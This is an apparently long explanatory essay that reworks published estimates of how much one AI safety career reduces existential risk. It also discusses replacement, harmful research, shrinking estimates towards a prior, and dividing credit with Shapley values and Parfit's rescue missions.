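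### Work that increases the risk

Someone trying to reduce a risk can increase it. Research that makes a dangerous technology more reliable may also make it more profitable, which attracts investment and leaves less time to prepare. A promising but mistaken result can lead others to spend years on the wrong problem. Even worthless work takes up the time of the people who read and supervise it, and exaggerated claims of progress may persuade governments that they don't need to act.

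Suppose that a newcomer's work has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by 1.4 per million and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected contribution is

0.7 × 1.4 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.56 per million,

or 40% of the benefit if the work were certain to help. If the possible harm is *k* times as large as the possible benefit and the chance of helping is *p*, the fraction that remains is *p* − (1 − *p*)*k*. With a 70% chance of helping, a harm twice as large as the benefit leaves only 10%, and one more than two and a third times as large makes the expected contribution negative.

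This correction is right only if 1.4 per million is the effect of work that helps. If the estimator derived it from a joint reduction that is net of the harm some members did, the figure already includes the average chance of harm. The newcomer should then adjust it only if their work is riskier or safer than average.

A newcomer who could find out early whether the work was harmful, and would stop if it was, would lose much less. With a perfect and immediate test, the expected contribution would be 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98 per million. Real tests are slower, and people are often reluctant to abandon their own projects. If others declined the same opportunity because they thought the work too risky, that is also a warning sign.

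Replacement reduces the harm a person adds as well as the benefit. MacAskill argues that an engineer who joins a petrochemical company to donate her salary need not increase total emissions, because the company would have hired someone else to do the same work, perhaps less carefully. 80,000 Hours replies that if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a large harm. It adds that most moral theories other than consequentialism forbid harming someone even if another person is about to do so, such as shooting a man just before a hitman does.

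People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the field's past research did more harm than good. Critics argue that much of it sped up AI development by making the systems easier to sell. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop this method, and it made chatbots far more useful. Some critics also think that work on current models draws researchers away from the harder problem of controlling much more capable ones, and would prefer theoretical work with no commercial use. Defenders reply that companies had strong reasons to develop commercially useful methods anyway, so safety researchers sped up their development only slightly. They also argue that nobody can learn to control advanced systems without experimenting on capable ones.

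Much of this dispute is about how much safety research speeds up the arrival of advanced AI, and how dangerous it is to have less time. Suppose that each year lost adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If the 1,000 people in the running example had brought the technology forward by a year, they would have cancelled their entire joint reduction. A newcomer would cancel a contribution of 1.4 per million by bringing it forward by about an hour and a quarter. Nobody can measure one person's effect on the arrival date that precisely, so researchers have to judge whether their work is likely to help by considering what it makes possible and who will use it.

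### The corrected figure

For a newcomer who is of average ability as far as they know, adds half a person to the field and has a 70% chance of helping, with an equal harm otherwise, the corrected contribution is

1.4 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.28 per million.

This is a fifth of the original figure. Multiplying the factors assumes that the newcomer is about as able as the people they displace. If a researcher 2.5 times as good as average has a 50% chance of displacing an average one, who then leaves the field, the combined factor for ability and replacement is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, not the 1.25 that multiplying gives. If the newcomer is only 0.3 times as good as average, the combined factor is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the field would be better off if they had not taken the post.

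Changing one factor at a time gives the following range, if the people displaced are again as able as the newcomer.

| Factor | Range | Contribution (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people in the field for each entrant | 0.1 to 1 | 0.06 to 0.56 |
| Ability, relative to average | 0.3 to 2.5 | 0.08 to 0.70 |
| Chance that the work helps | 40% to 90% | −0.14 to 0.56 |

The result is most sensitive to the chance that the work helps. Raising that chance from 70% to 80%, an increase of one seventh, increases the contribution by half. Raising either of the other factors by a seventh increases it by only a seventh. At a 50% chance, the contribution is zero, however able or hard to replace the person is. Below 50%, a more able person does more harm in expectation.

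## Published estimates of one person's contribution

Published estimates of how much one career in AI safety adds to the reduction in existential risk range from 0.01 to 286 per million, a factor of nearly 30,000. Most come from posts on discussion sites, and their authors usually describe them as rough. They are still worth reworking because the authors state their inputs, so readers can trace the differences to particular assumptions.

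*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, by Nikola Jurkovic, contains three models of a field of 350 people, though the field has since grown. An April 2026 estimate on LessWrong has a low version and a median version. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) describes a calculator for the same purpose, which Hazem, a first-year university student, wrote to help choose between a career in AI safety and one in business. The table restates their results in the common unit.

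| Estimate | Size of the field | What the figure measures | Per million per career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, skewed contributions | 350 people | Average share (the median is 31) | 286 |
| Jurkovic, logarithmic | 350 people | Marginal contribution | 49 |
| Jurkovic, logarithmic, with the 2025 headcount | 1,100 people | Marginal contribution | 16 |
| Jurkovic, linear | 350 people | Marginal contribution | 10 |
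| LessWrong, median | 2,500 people | Average share | 10 |
| LessWrong, low | 10,000 people | Average share | 0.01 |
| Hazem, 0.75% risk | 15,000 researcher-years | Marginal contribution | 0.02 |
| Hazem, 25% risk | 15,000 researcher-years | Marginal contribution | 0.6 |

Only Hazem's figures allow for the chance that someone else would have done the work, and none of the figures allows for harm.

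### Three models of a field of 350

Jurkovic's logarithmic model assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of people. The next person to join a field of 350 then adds

20 ÷ ln 100,000 ÷ 350 = 0.005 percentage points,

or just under 50 per million. Jurkovic gives it as 49.

The linear model assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points, or about 10 in a million for each of the 9,650 newcomers. This is a fifth of the logarithmic figure, even though the logarithmic curve gives a smaller total reduction of 5.8 points for the same growth. The logarithmic figure is higher because the earliest newcomers account for much more of that reduction than the later ones.

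In the third model, the 350 people together are already lowering the risk by ten percentage points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction. The mean contribution is ten points divided by 350, or 286 per million. The median is 31 per million, and the 90th percentile is 269 per million, which is still below the mean. Jurkovic's percentiles follow a power law. If the same law holds to the top of the field, the most effective person accounts for about 3.2 of the ten points.

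The models behind the estimates of 286 and 49 per million almost agree about how much the field has reduced the risk. On the logarithmic curve, 350 people have lowered it by 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 per million each, which is close to the 286. The 49 is the marginal contribution, which equals that average divided by ln 350 (about 5.9), so it is the better starting point for someone deciding whether to join. If newcomers vary in ability as much as existing members do, and diminishing returns reduce all their contributions by the same proportion, the median newcomer adds only about 5 per million.

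Reductions this large need a high starting risk, and Jurkovic assumes that the risk from AI is above 20%.

### Counting the field

The logarithmic model is not very sensitive to the size of the ideal workforce. If achieving the 20 points took ten million people instead of 100,000, the next person's contribution would fall only from 50 to 35 per million. The size of the current workforce matters far more, because the next person's contribution is inversely proportional to it.

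*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that about 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in policy and other non-technical work. The non-technical total was uncertain from the start. One reader checked the list, found that several organisations had few or no staff working on AI safety, and cut the total from 93 to about 42. Adding people at two organisations missing from the list raised it to about 55.

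By September 2025, a count using the same method had reached about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, and Hazem uses the total of 1,100. The method lists organisations and estimates their staff, mostly from their websites. It misses people who work on safety in university departments or companies that do not describe themselves as working on safety, and the list included few Chinese groups. A member of one research centre said it had 18 technical staff, but the count included only 10. The count can also be too high. A member of another centre, listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks from very advanced AI.

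Jurkovic's logarithmic model puts the next person's contribution at 16 per million if the field has 1,100 people. The LessWrong estimate, based on several conversations, is that the field had about 2,000 people in April 2026, which would reduce the contribution to about 9 per million. This estimate of the field's size rests on weaker evidence than the 2025 count, but technical research is growing by around 20% a year, so the 2025 count is already too low.

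The estimate also depends on how much of the field's work is useful. A reader of the LessWrong estimate suggested that many safety researchers mainly make products easier to sell, and its author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 of the 2,000 do useful work should adjust the figure. If those 200 account for the whole reduction, their average share is ten times the average across all 2,000, and the other 1,800 contribute nothing. As with differences in ability, this raises a newcomer's estimate only if they have reason to think their own work will be useful.

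Headcounts also leave out AI systems, which now do some safety research. The effect on a newcomer's estimated contribution depends on whether these systems make researchers more productive or do separate work. If they double every researcher's output, including the newcomer's, the newcomer adds the same fraction to the total as before, so on a logarithmic curve their contribution is unchanged. If the systems instead do as much work as all the existing researchers combined, and that amount doesn't depend on the number of researchers, the newcomer adds half as large a fraction and contributes half as much.

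### Dividing by the headcount

The LessWrong estimate divides an assumed joint reduction by an assumed number of people. In the low version, 20 years of research have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1%, and 10,000 people share the credit:

0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 per million.

In the median version, five years of research have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 5%. Dividing the credit among 2,500 people gives an expected reduction of 10 per million for each person. The chance of success differs between the versions by a factor of 50, the size of the reduction by a factor of 5, and the number of people by a factor of 4. Multiplied together, these differences account for the whole factor of 1,000.

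The author multiplies these reductions directly by the years of life at stake, which treats 1% and 5% as percentage points. If they are relative reductions in a 10% risk, both results are ten times too high. Both results are also average shares. On a logarithmic curve starting from one person, the marginal contribution in the median version would be 10 ÷ ln 2,500, or about 1.3 per million. Treating the reduction as relative as well would lower this to about 0.13 per million.

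The same issue arose with Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022), the one earlier attempt that Hazem found. Taylor gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would otherwise go wrong and safety work could matter, then divided this by the expected number of people in the field. If there were 1,000 people, each person's share would be 100 per million in those scenarios. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. On the logarithmic curve, 500 people would have 90% of that chance, and the thousandth person would add about 14 per million instead of 100.

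The commenter suggested spreading the chance of success over successive doublings of effort, with each doubling lowering the risk by perhaps 5 to 10% of its current level. Taylor instead added a correction in which each further person contributes a fixed percentage less than the one before. The user sets the rate of decline by estimating how much the field would achieve with half as many people. If it would achieve 75% as much, one more person adds about 27% of the average person's contribution, and this falls to 5.5% if it would achieve 90% as much.

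On the logarithmic curve, half the people in a field of 1,000 would also achieve 90% as much as the full field, but one more person would add 14% of the average person's contribution. Estimates that agree on the effect of halving a field can therefore still differ by more than a factor of two on how much the next person adds. Another commenter doubted that any smooth curve was suitable, because one gifted researcher might achieve little alone but a great deal with an organisation around them.

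Taylor's main conclusion was that the expected value of AI safety work would seem small only to someone confident that the field will have plenty of people, that their work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably die out soon anyway. Using a person's marginal contribution instead of the average lowers the estimates in every scenario, but Taylor counted so many future people that the totals could still be large.

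### A calculator with a mistaken input

Hazem tried to make every assumption modest. Hazem assumed that a student who graduates in 2029 will work for 3.6 years, until artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is expected to arrive and make further safety work useless. Because beginners produce less than experienced researchers, Hazem counted those years as 1.7 years of average work. Hazem took the figures for beginners from Kyvik's study of Norwegian universities, assuming that beginners belong to the less productive half of researchers.

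The whole field amounts to about 15,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of that total lowers the risk by 5% of its current level. The student's 1.7 years are 0.00016 of a doubling, and so lower the risk by 8.4 per million of its current level. With a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, and a 30% allowance for the part of the work that nobody else would have done, the contribution is

8.4 × 0.0075 × 0.3 = 0.019 per million.

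Hazem attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate had been 25%, and that even its least worried member had given more than 0.75%. Hazem acknowledged the mistake and could not remember where the number had come from, but suspected that the cause was failing to check it while using an AI model to find sources. Replacing 0.75% with 25% raises the contribution to 0.6 per million. Hazem also warned that other numbers in the post were probably wrong, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

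Hazem's published figure of $13.6 million in donations is also twice what the inputs imply. Hazem estimates that about 90 billion lives are at stake, counting future generations, and takes $4,000 as the cost of saving a life through charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. A contribution of 0.019 per million is then worth about 1,700 lives, or $6.8 million in donations.

Nothing in the post explains the difference. In a comment, Hazem mentions a cut of 7% per doubling instead of 5%, but that would raise the result only to $9.6 million. The 90 billion includes a 50% allowance for catastrophes from which humanity could recover. Omitting that allowance would roughly close the gap, but nothing confirms that the calculator omits it. Another published figure also doesn't match the formula. Lowering the cut per doubling from 5% to 3% should reduce the result by about two fifths,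 but Hazem reports a fall from $5.1 million a year to $1 million.

The $5.1 million is the amount someone would have to donate each year to do as much good as the researcher. It is more than $13.6 million divided by 3.6 years because Hazem discounts the donations. If advanced AI arrives and goes well, it might soon end poverty and save the same children anyway, and if it goes badly, they might die within a few years. Hazem estimates that a donation keeps 74% of its value on average. With that discount, the stated inputs give about $2.5 million a year instead.

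Jurkovic's logarithmic model gives 16 per million for a field of 1,100 people, more than 800 times Hazem's 0.02 per million. A factor of 8 arises because Jurkovic's newcomer adds one person to 1,100, while Hazem's student adds one part in 8,800 to the field's accumulated work. Another factor of 3.3 comes from Hazem's allowance for replacement. The remaining factor of about 32 arises because doubling the field lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points in Jurkovic's model and by less than 0.04 points in Hazem's.

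Almost all of that factor of 32 comes from the mistaken input. If the risk is 25%, a 5% cut is 1.25 percentage points, almost the same as Jurkovic's figure. The two authors therefore make nearly the same assumption about how much extra work helps, despite their very different results.

### What a donation buys

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) collects estimates of how much a $10,000 donation would lower three risks over the next hundred years. Each estimate is the donor's proportional share of the effect of a large programme.

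| Work | Risk over 100 years | Programme | Relative cut | Absolute reduction for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | $250 billion | 1% | 1 in 50 trillion |
| Asteroids | 1 in 15 billion | $1.2 billion | 5% | 1 in 33,000 trillion |

The figure for AI safety is 0.0001 per million. At the same rate, a career that costs $1 million, such as ten years at $100,000 a year, would contribute 0.01 per million. This is close to Hazem's original result and the low LessWrong estimate, which also use deliberately cautious inputs. Kosonen uses 0.1% as a very conservative figure for the risk, although the AI experts in the survey Kosonen draws on gave a median of 5% for an outcome as bad as human extinction. With 5%, the same career would contribute 0.5 per million.

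The gap between AI and asteroids comes entirely from the starting risks. A dollar spent on asteroids removes about four times as large a fraction of the risk as a dollar spent on AI safety, but the asteroid risk is 15 million times smaller. For pandemics, the starting risk is 22 times smaller than for AI, and the fraction removed per dollar is 250 times smaller. The pandemic programme strengthens healthcare systems, so it has large benefits besides preventing extinction.

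The asteroid estimate has the best evidence behind it. Astronomers are confident that they have found every asteroid wider than ten kilometres in at least 99% of the sky, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 150 million that an undiscovered one hits the Earth in the next century. Assuming such an impact has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction is about 1 in 15 billion. The 5% cut in that risk from finding the asteroid in advance is also an assumption.

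Asteroids also provide a rare example of diminishing returns in work on a catastrophic risk. According to Kosonen, NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which tracks objects near the Earth, lowered the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 2,000 trillion for every $100. That is more than a thousand times what the same money would achieve now that astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids. An estimate of a new donation's value based on the survey's average results would overstate it by the same factor.

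Kosonen compares these donations with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 2.5 lives for $10,000. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the AI donation saves 0.8 of a life in expectation. It saves more lives than the nets only if more than 25 billion lives depend on avoiding the catastrophe, which requires counting future people. If the risk of catastrophe were 5%, the donation would save 40 of the people now alive in expectation.

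### Inputs with and without evidence

Most of the spread in the career estimates comes from a few inputs, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Input | Range in estimates and forecasts | Effect on the result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of an AI catastrophe | 0.38% to 25% | Factor of 66 | Forecasts and surveys |
| Average share or marginal contribution | – | Factor of about 7 | None needed, but the size depends on the curve |
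| Relative cut per doubling of effort | 3% to 10% | Factor of 3 | None |
| People in the field | 1,100 to 2,000 | Factor of about 2 | Incomplete counts |

Forecasts of the risk vary widely, even among people who have discussed it with one another. Hazem cites a tournament in which 89 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 80 experts exchanged arguments. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median of 5% and a mean of about 9% for an outcome as bad as extinction. In Hazem's calculator, these four figures give contributions between 0.01 and 0.23 per million. Some of the variation may come from different definitions, since Samotsvety's 25% is for an AI catastrophe and not only for extinction.

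The cut per doubling is not known, even though the range of estimates is narrow. A commenter on Taylor's post offered 5 to 10% as an illustration. Hazem took the 5% from that comment and says nobody has measured the figure. Kosonen's 1% for a billion dollars and Jurkovic's 20 points for 100,000 people are also assumptions. If present research turns out to be useless for much more advanced systems, the true figure is zero, and so is every contribution in the tables that depends on AI safety research.

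The evidence for the replacement allowance is hard to interpret. Applications to MATS, a large training programme in AI safety, have grown by a factor of 1.8 each year, while the number of researchers in the field has grown by a factor of only 1.25. Hazem treats this as a sign that a newcomer is not fully replaceable, but it could as easily mean that more people are competing for each post, which would make each of them easier to replace.

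Commenters on Hazem's post thought its most important omission was the chance of doing harm. In reply, Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which would leave 80% of the benefit. Another commenter pointed to a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it does have an effect, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, 40% of the benefit remains, but nobody has data that would decide between the 80% and 40% figures.

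*The impact you might have working on AI safety* starts from how much sooner one person's work would lead to a solution, rather than from the cut per doubling. The work matters if a world-ending AI would have arrived after the new date but before the old one. If the chance of such a system arriving around that time is 2% a year, bringing the solution forward by one day lowers the risk by 0.02 ÷ 365, or 55 per million. A contribution of 10 per million therefore means bringing it forward by less than four and a half hours. A gain in hours is easier to picture than a cut per doubling, but no easier to estimate. The model's author calls its assumptions "very strong, and wrong", and does not know whether better ones would raise or lower the result.

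### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued that people should not take estimates like these literally, even if they are unbiased. When most of the inputs are guesses, an unusually high result is more likely than a moderate one to come from errors in those guesses. He recommended combining the estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before doing the calculation, and giving the estimate less weight the less reliable it is. His own prior was sceptical, because the longer GiveWell's staff examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they usually found in it.

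Suppose someone's prior for a career's contribution is centred on 0.1 per million, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and they then calculate a contribution of 10 per million. If the prior and the calculation's error are both lognormal, the combined estimate depends on the size of the typical error as follows.

| Typical error in the calculation | Median afterwards (per million) | Mean afterwards (per million) |
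|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Factor of 10 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Factor of 100 | 0.25 | 2.1 |

The published estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, so the last row is not too pessimistic. The mean, which gives the expected value, shrinks much less than the median because it includes a small chance of a very large contribution. It also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's upper tail, where nobody has any observations.

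Karnofsky thought that people can rarely make this adjustment properly by explicit calculation, and that most who try adjust far too little, even when they think they are being conservative. He preferred to combine several kinds of evidence, including intuition. The argument is especially strong for AI safety because nobody can observe how many catastrophes a safety researcher has prevented, whereas GiveWell can check its global health estimates against results.

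The choice of prior can still determine the result. Someone who bases it on typical charities will shrink a high estimate severely, while someone who thinks that few people have worked on a large risk may expect an unusually high contribution. Some authors, such as Hazem and Kosonen, deliberately chose low inputs, so shrinking their results may count the same caution twice. The prior in this example would raise the low LessWrong estimate of 0.01 per million, because the prior is centred on 0.1 per million.

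## Dividing the credit among contributors

If each member of a group claims credit for how much higher the risk would have been without them, the claims rarely add up to the group's actual reduction. Ana's and Ben's claims totaled twice the actual reduction, and would have totaled zero if either of them could have done the whole task alone. The claims of the 1,000 people on the logarithmic curve total only about a seventh of the reduction they achieve together.

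Sempere's 2019 essay *Shapley values* uses the invention of calculus as an example. Newton and Leibniz invented it independently at about the same time. If either man had been absent, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero. Dividing each person's counterfactual contribution by the number of contributors would give the right total for Ana and Ben, but it would still give Newton and Leibniz zero each.

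A foundation that paid both Ana and Ben and added up their reports could believe it had bought two percentage points of risk reduction instead of one. EA Forum's *Shapley values* attributes this double counting to people not considering what would happen if the others did not cooperate.

### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule whose shares always add up to the total. In *Shapley Value*, Hart (2008) describes it as an "a priori evaluation" of each player's prospects in a game with several players.

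Let *v*(*S*) be the reduction that a set of people *S* would achieve without anyone else, and let *n* be the number of contributors. The Shapley value of contributor *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where |*S*| is the number of people in *S*, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is *i*'s marginal contribution to that set. The first is the chance that, if the contributors arrive in random order, the people who arrive before *i* are exactly the members of *S*. There are |*S*|! ways to arrange the people before *i*, (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange those after, and *n*! orders altogether.

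Suppose that two teams together lower the risk by one percentage point. Each team's credit is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. If the task needs both teams, the first adds nothing and the second adds the whole point, so each is credited with half a point, or 5,000 per million. If either team is enough, the first adds the whole point and the second adds nothing, so each still gets half a point. The same averaging gives 7.5 points to each of two teams that each halve a 20% risk, because a team removes 10 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second. Crediting each team with only the 5 points it removes when it comes second would leave 5 of the 15 points unassigned.

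| | Joint reduction (points) | Marginal contribution of each team | Sum of marginal contributions | Shapley value of each team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs both teams | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Either team is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each team halves a 20% risk | 15 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, calls efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity:

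- Efficiency: the shares add up to the joint reduction.
- Symmetry: two people who would add the same amount to every set of the others get equal shares.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a group does two projects whose reductions add up, each person's share of the whole is the sum of their shares in the two projects.

If a project needs every member of some set and nobody else, people outside the set add nothing, so they get nothing, and the members are alike, so they split the reduction equally. Any other project is equivalent to a sum of such projects, some with a minus sign, so additivity determines its shares and only one rule is possible. For example, a one-point task that either of two teams could do alone is equivalent to a one-point project that needs only the first team, plus one that needs only the second, minus one that needs both.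 The first team's share is 1 + 0 − 0.5, or half a point. Neyman showed that this result can be reached without considering unrelated projects, by applying the axioms only to what subgroups of the same contributors could achieve and to sums and differences of those amounts.

### Identical and replaceable contributors

If all the contributors are alike, symmetry and efficiency alone imply that each person gets the average share, which is the joint reduction divided by the number of people. In the running example, this is 10 per million whatever the shape of the curve, although on the logarithmic curve one more person adds only 1.4 per million.

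The difference comes from orders in which a person arrives early. On the logarithmic curve, the first 32 people achieve half of the reduction. A given person is among them in only 3.2% of random orders, but those orders account for half of that person's 10 per million. Someone who joins a field that already has 1,000 people can't be among the first 32, so at least half of their Shapley value comes from orders that can't occur.

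When contributors differ, the value depends partly on how easily others could replace them. Suppose that Ana and Carla can each design the vaccine, but only Ben can manufacture it. Neither designer makes any difference if the other is available. Ben completes the vaccine unless he is the first of the three to arrive. He therefore gets two thirds of the 10,000 per million, or about 6,667, and the two designers get about 1,667 each.

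Sempere applies the same reasoning to a job with several equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the employer gets 75% of the credit and each applicant gets 8.3%. For seven applicants he gives 85.7% and 2.4%, but those are the values for six, and the correct values are 87.5% and 1.8%. As the number of applicants grows, nearly all the credit goes to the employer.

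Shapley values are harder to calculate for a large group of people whose contributions differ. A thousand people can form about 10³⁰¹ sets, and the formula requires the risk reduction that each set would achieve. Sampling random orders of contributors cuts the computing time, but still requires estimates of what hundreds of people would have achieved without the rest.

### Parfit's rescue missions

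Parfit had already asked whether people should decide what to do by comparing their shares of a joint result. In his First Rescue Mission, floodwater is rising around a hundred miners in a shaft. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform as its counterweight. Five people can help, but one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If she does, the remaining four will save the miners.

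On what Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view, each person produces an equal share of the joint benefit. If all five go to the platform, each saves the equivalent of 20 lives. The fifth rescuer would conclude that she should join, since 20 is more than the ten people she could otherwise save. But the miners will survive whether or not she joins, so if she does, those ten people die needlessly.

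Parfit considers a revision in which the rescuer would subtract from her share whatever her presence takes from the others' shares. Four rescuers would have been credited with 25 lives each, and five are credited with 20 each, so her joining reduces the other four's credit by 5 lives each, or 20 in total. Her net contribution is therefore zero, and she should go and save the ten.

The revised view fails in Parfit's Second Rescue Mission. Only four people can reach the platform, and the hundred miners die unless all four go. One of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the mission is only 25 lives, so if she followed the view, she would save the fifty and the miners would die. Parfit revises the view again so that she also counts any increase she causes in the other people's shares. The other three would save nobody without her and save 25 each with her, so her total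 is 25 + 75 = 100 lives.

After both revisions, her figure is the number of lives that depend on what she does. The same is true under any rule whose shares always add up to the total. Everyone's shares add up to the total with her work, and the others' shares would add up to the total without it, so her share plus the change in theirs equals the difference between the two totals. In the running example, person number 1,001 has a share of 9.99 per million but reduces the shares of the other 1,000 by a combined 8.55 per million, which leaves 1.4 per million.

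Parfit concludes that the act that benefits people most is the one that leaves them better off by the greatest net amount, even if other people's acts also helped cause the benefit. Each of the four people in the Second Rescue Mission can say that she saves a hundred lives, provided she adds that she does so with the others' help.

A naive Shapley calculation makes the same mistake as the share-of-the-total view in the First Rescue Mission. If any four of the five rescuers are enough, the five are interchangeable and each gets 20 lives, so the fifth rescuer would stay with the miners. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, replies that the calculation should include her ability to save the other ten. She then adds ten lives if she is the first, second or third to arrive, and a hundred if she is the fourth. If she is the fifth, she adds nothing by standing on the platform and ten by going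 elsewhere. Her Shapley value is therefore

(10 + 10 + 10 + 100 + 0) ÷ 5 = 26 lives

if she joins the mission, and 28 if she goes elsewhere. In the Second Rescue Mission, the corresponding figures are 62.5 if she joins and 50 if she goes elsewhere.

Sempere's version recommends the right act in both cases, but the averaging isn't the reason. The person deciding has two options that differ only in the full group's total, which is 100 lives for one and 110 for the other. The formula gives each of the five members a fifth of that difference. Choosing the act with the higher Shapley value is therefore the same as choosing the act with the higher total, as Parfit recommended.

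### When others are still deciding

Sempere's main argument for using Shapley values concerns people who choose at the same time. Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. One large project costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units, and two smaller projects each cost $1,000 and are worth 10 units. If both donors give to the large project, each can claim all 15 units. If they fund one small project each, each can claim only 10, although the total rises from 15 to 20. Donors who want the biggest claim will therefore choose the large project. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 units if they fund the large project together and 10 if they fund one small project each, so donors who want the highest Shapley value will choose the small projects.

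Toby Ord replied that this depends on whether Bob's decision is still open. If Bob has already given his money to the large project, Alice can either complete it and produce 15 units or fund a small one and produce 10. If she credited herself with only half of the 15 units, she would compare 7.5 with 10 and choose the worse outcome. Ord suggested treating choices that others have made, or will certainly make, as part of the circumstances, and dividing credit only among people whose decisions are still open.

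If Bob has not decided, Alice's choice resembles the one Ana faced over the vaccine. Giving to the large project gains 5 units if Bob does the same and loses 10 if he doesn't, so she should give to it only if she is more than two-thirds sure that he will too. This calculation doesn't use anyone's share of the credit. If Alice and Bob can talk, they will agree to fund the small projects.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) gives a similar answer for four people who can save 100 lives by working together or 50 each by working alone. If the others would also leave when one of them does, leaving saves 200 lives instead of 100. Joining is better only if the other three will join regardless, and in that case it does save more people. The apparent objection to counterfactual reasoning came from wrongly assuming that the others' choices were fixed.

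Another objection to Shapley values is that they can favor a project that would probably be funded anyway. A donor with $5,000 might have two options. The first project needs exactly $5,000 to save three lives and has a 99.9% chance of getting it from someone else. The second would save one life and will get nothing without this donor. Splitting the credit equally with the other funder gives the donor 1.5 lives for the first project and one for the second, but the expected number of extra lives saved is 0.003 for the first and one for the second. A donor who used the naive Shapley value would choose the first project and give up more than 300 times as much expected benefit as they gained.

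David Manheim defended Shapley values in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. In his example, three teams each have an independent 50% chance of producing a vaccine. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If a vaccine is worth three times the cost of an attempt, 12.5% of its value does not cover that cost, so Manheim worried that funders would support none of the teams.

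A commenter pointed out that the figure of 12.5% assumes that the other two teams are certain to try. If they drop out, the remaining team has a 50% chance of making the difference, and its attempt is worth one and a half times its cost. The best plan is for exactly one team to go ahead. The Shapley value would also have led all three to stop, because it gives each team 29.2% of the vaccine's value, or 0.875 times the cost of its attempt.

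Choosing work by Shapley value can also lead too many people to work on the same problem. In another example from the same discussion, restated here in the common unit, three teams can each attempt a project with an independent 50% chance of success, or do other work that lowers the risk by 2,000 per million. If at least one attempt succeeds, the risk falls by 8,000 per million. If all three teams try, the expected reduction is 7,000 and each team's Shapley value is 2,333, which seems better than 2,000. But the third attempt adds only 1,000, so the total would rise to 8,000 if that team did the other work instead.

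Sempere offers an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together achieve the most per dollar. The proof fails when returns diminish and people use their shares to choose between fields. Suppose that, alongside the field in the running example, there is a second field where each person lowers the risk by 5 per million, however many join. People who compare Shapley values will keep entering the first field until the average share there falls to 5 per million, at about 2,230 people. People who compare marginal contributions will stop at about 290. If all 2,230 enter the first field, the risk falls by about 11,200 per million, compared with about 17,900 if 290 enter it and the other 1,940 choose the second.

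Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool for deciding what to fund, and edited his essay to say so. He still thought that just telling people to estimate counterfactuals better was unhelpful, because the hard part is predicting how others will respond. Funders adjust to one another year after year. If each withholds money from a project they all value, hoping another will pay, the project may get nothing.

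Sempere raises a related worry about Ord's proposal. If Alice always treats Bob's commitments as fixed, Bob can commit early to a project he likes and draw her money into it. Alice therefore has good reason to consider how her choices this year will affect what Bob does next year. But those effects are consequences of her choices, so they already belong in her counterfactual contribution.

People who coordinate fully can avoid the problem. If a group decides as a whole, it can count as one agent, and for a single agent the Shapley value and the counterfactual contribution are the same. The group compares the total each plan would produce, picks the best plan and assigns people to tasks. It needs individual shares only if its members later want to divide the credit.

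### Who counts as a contributor

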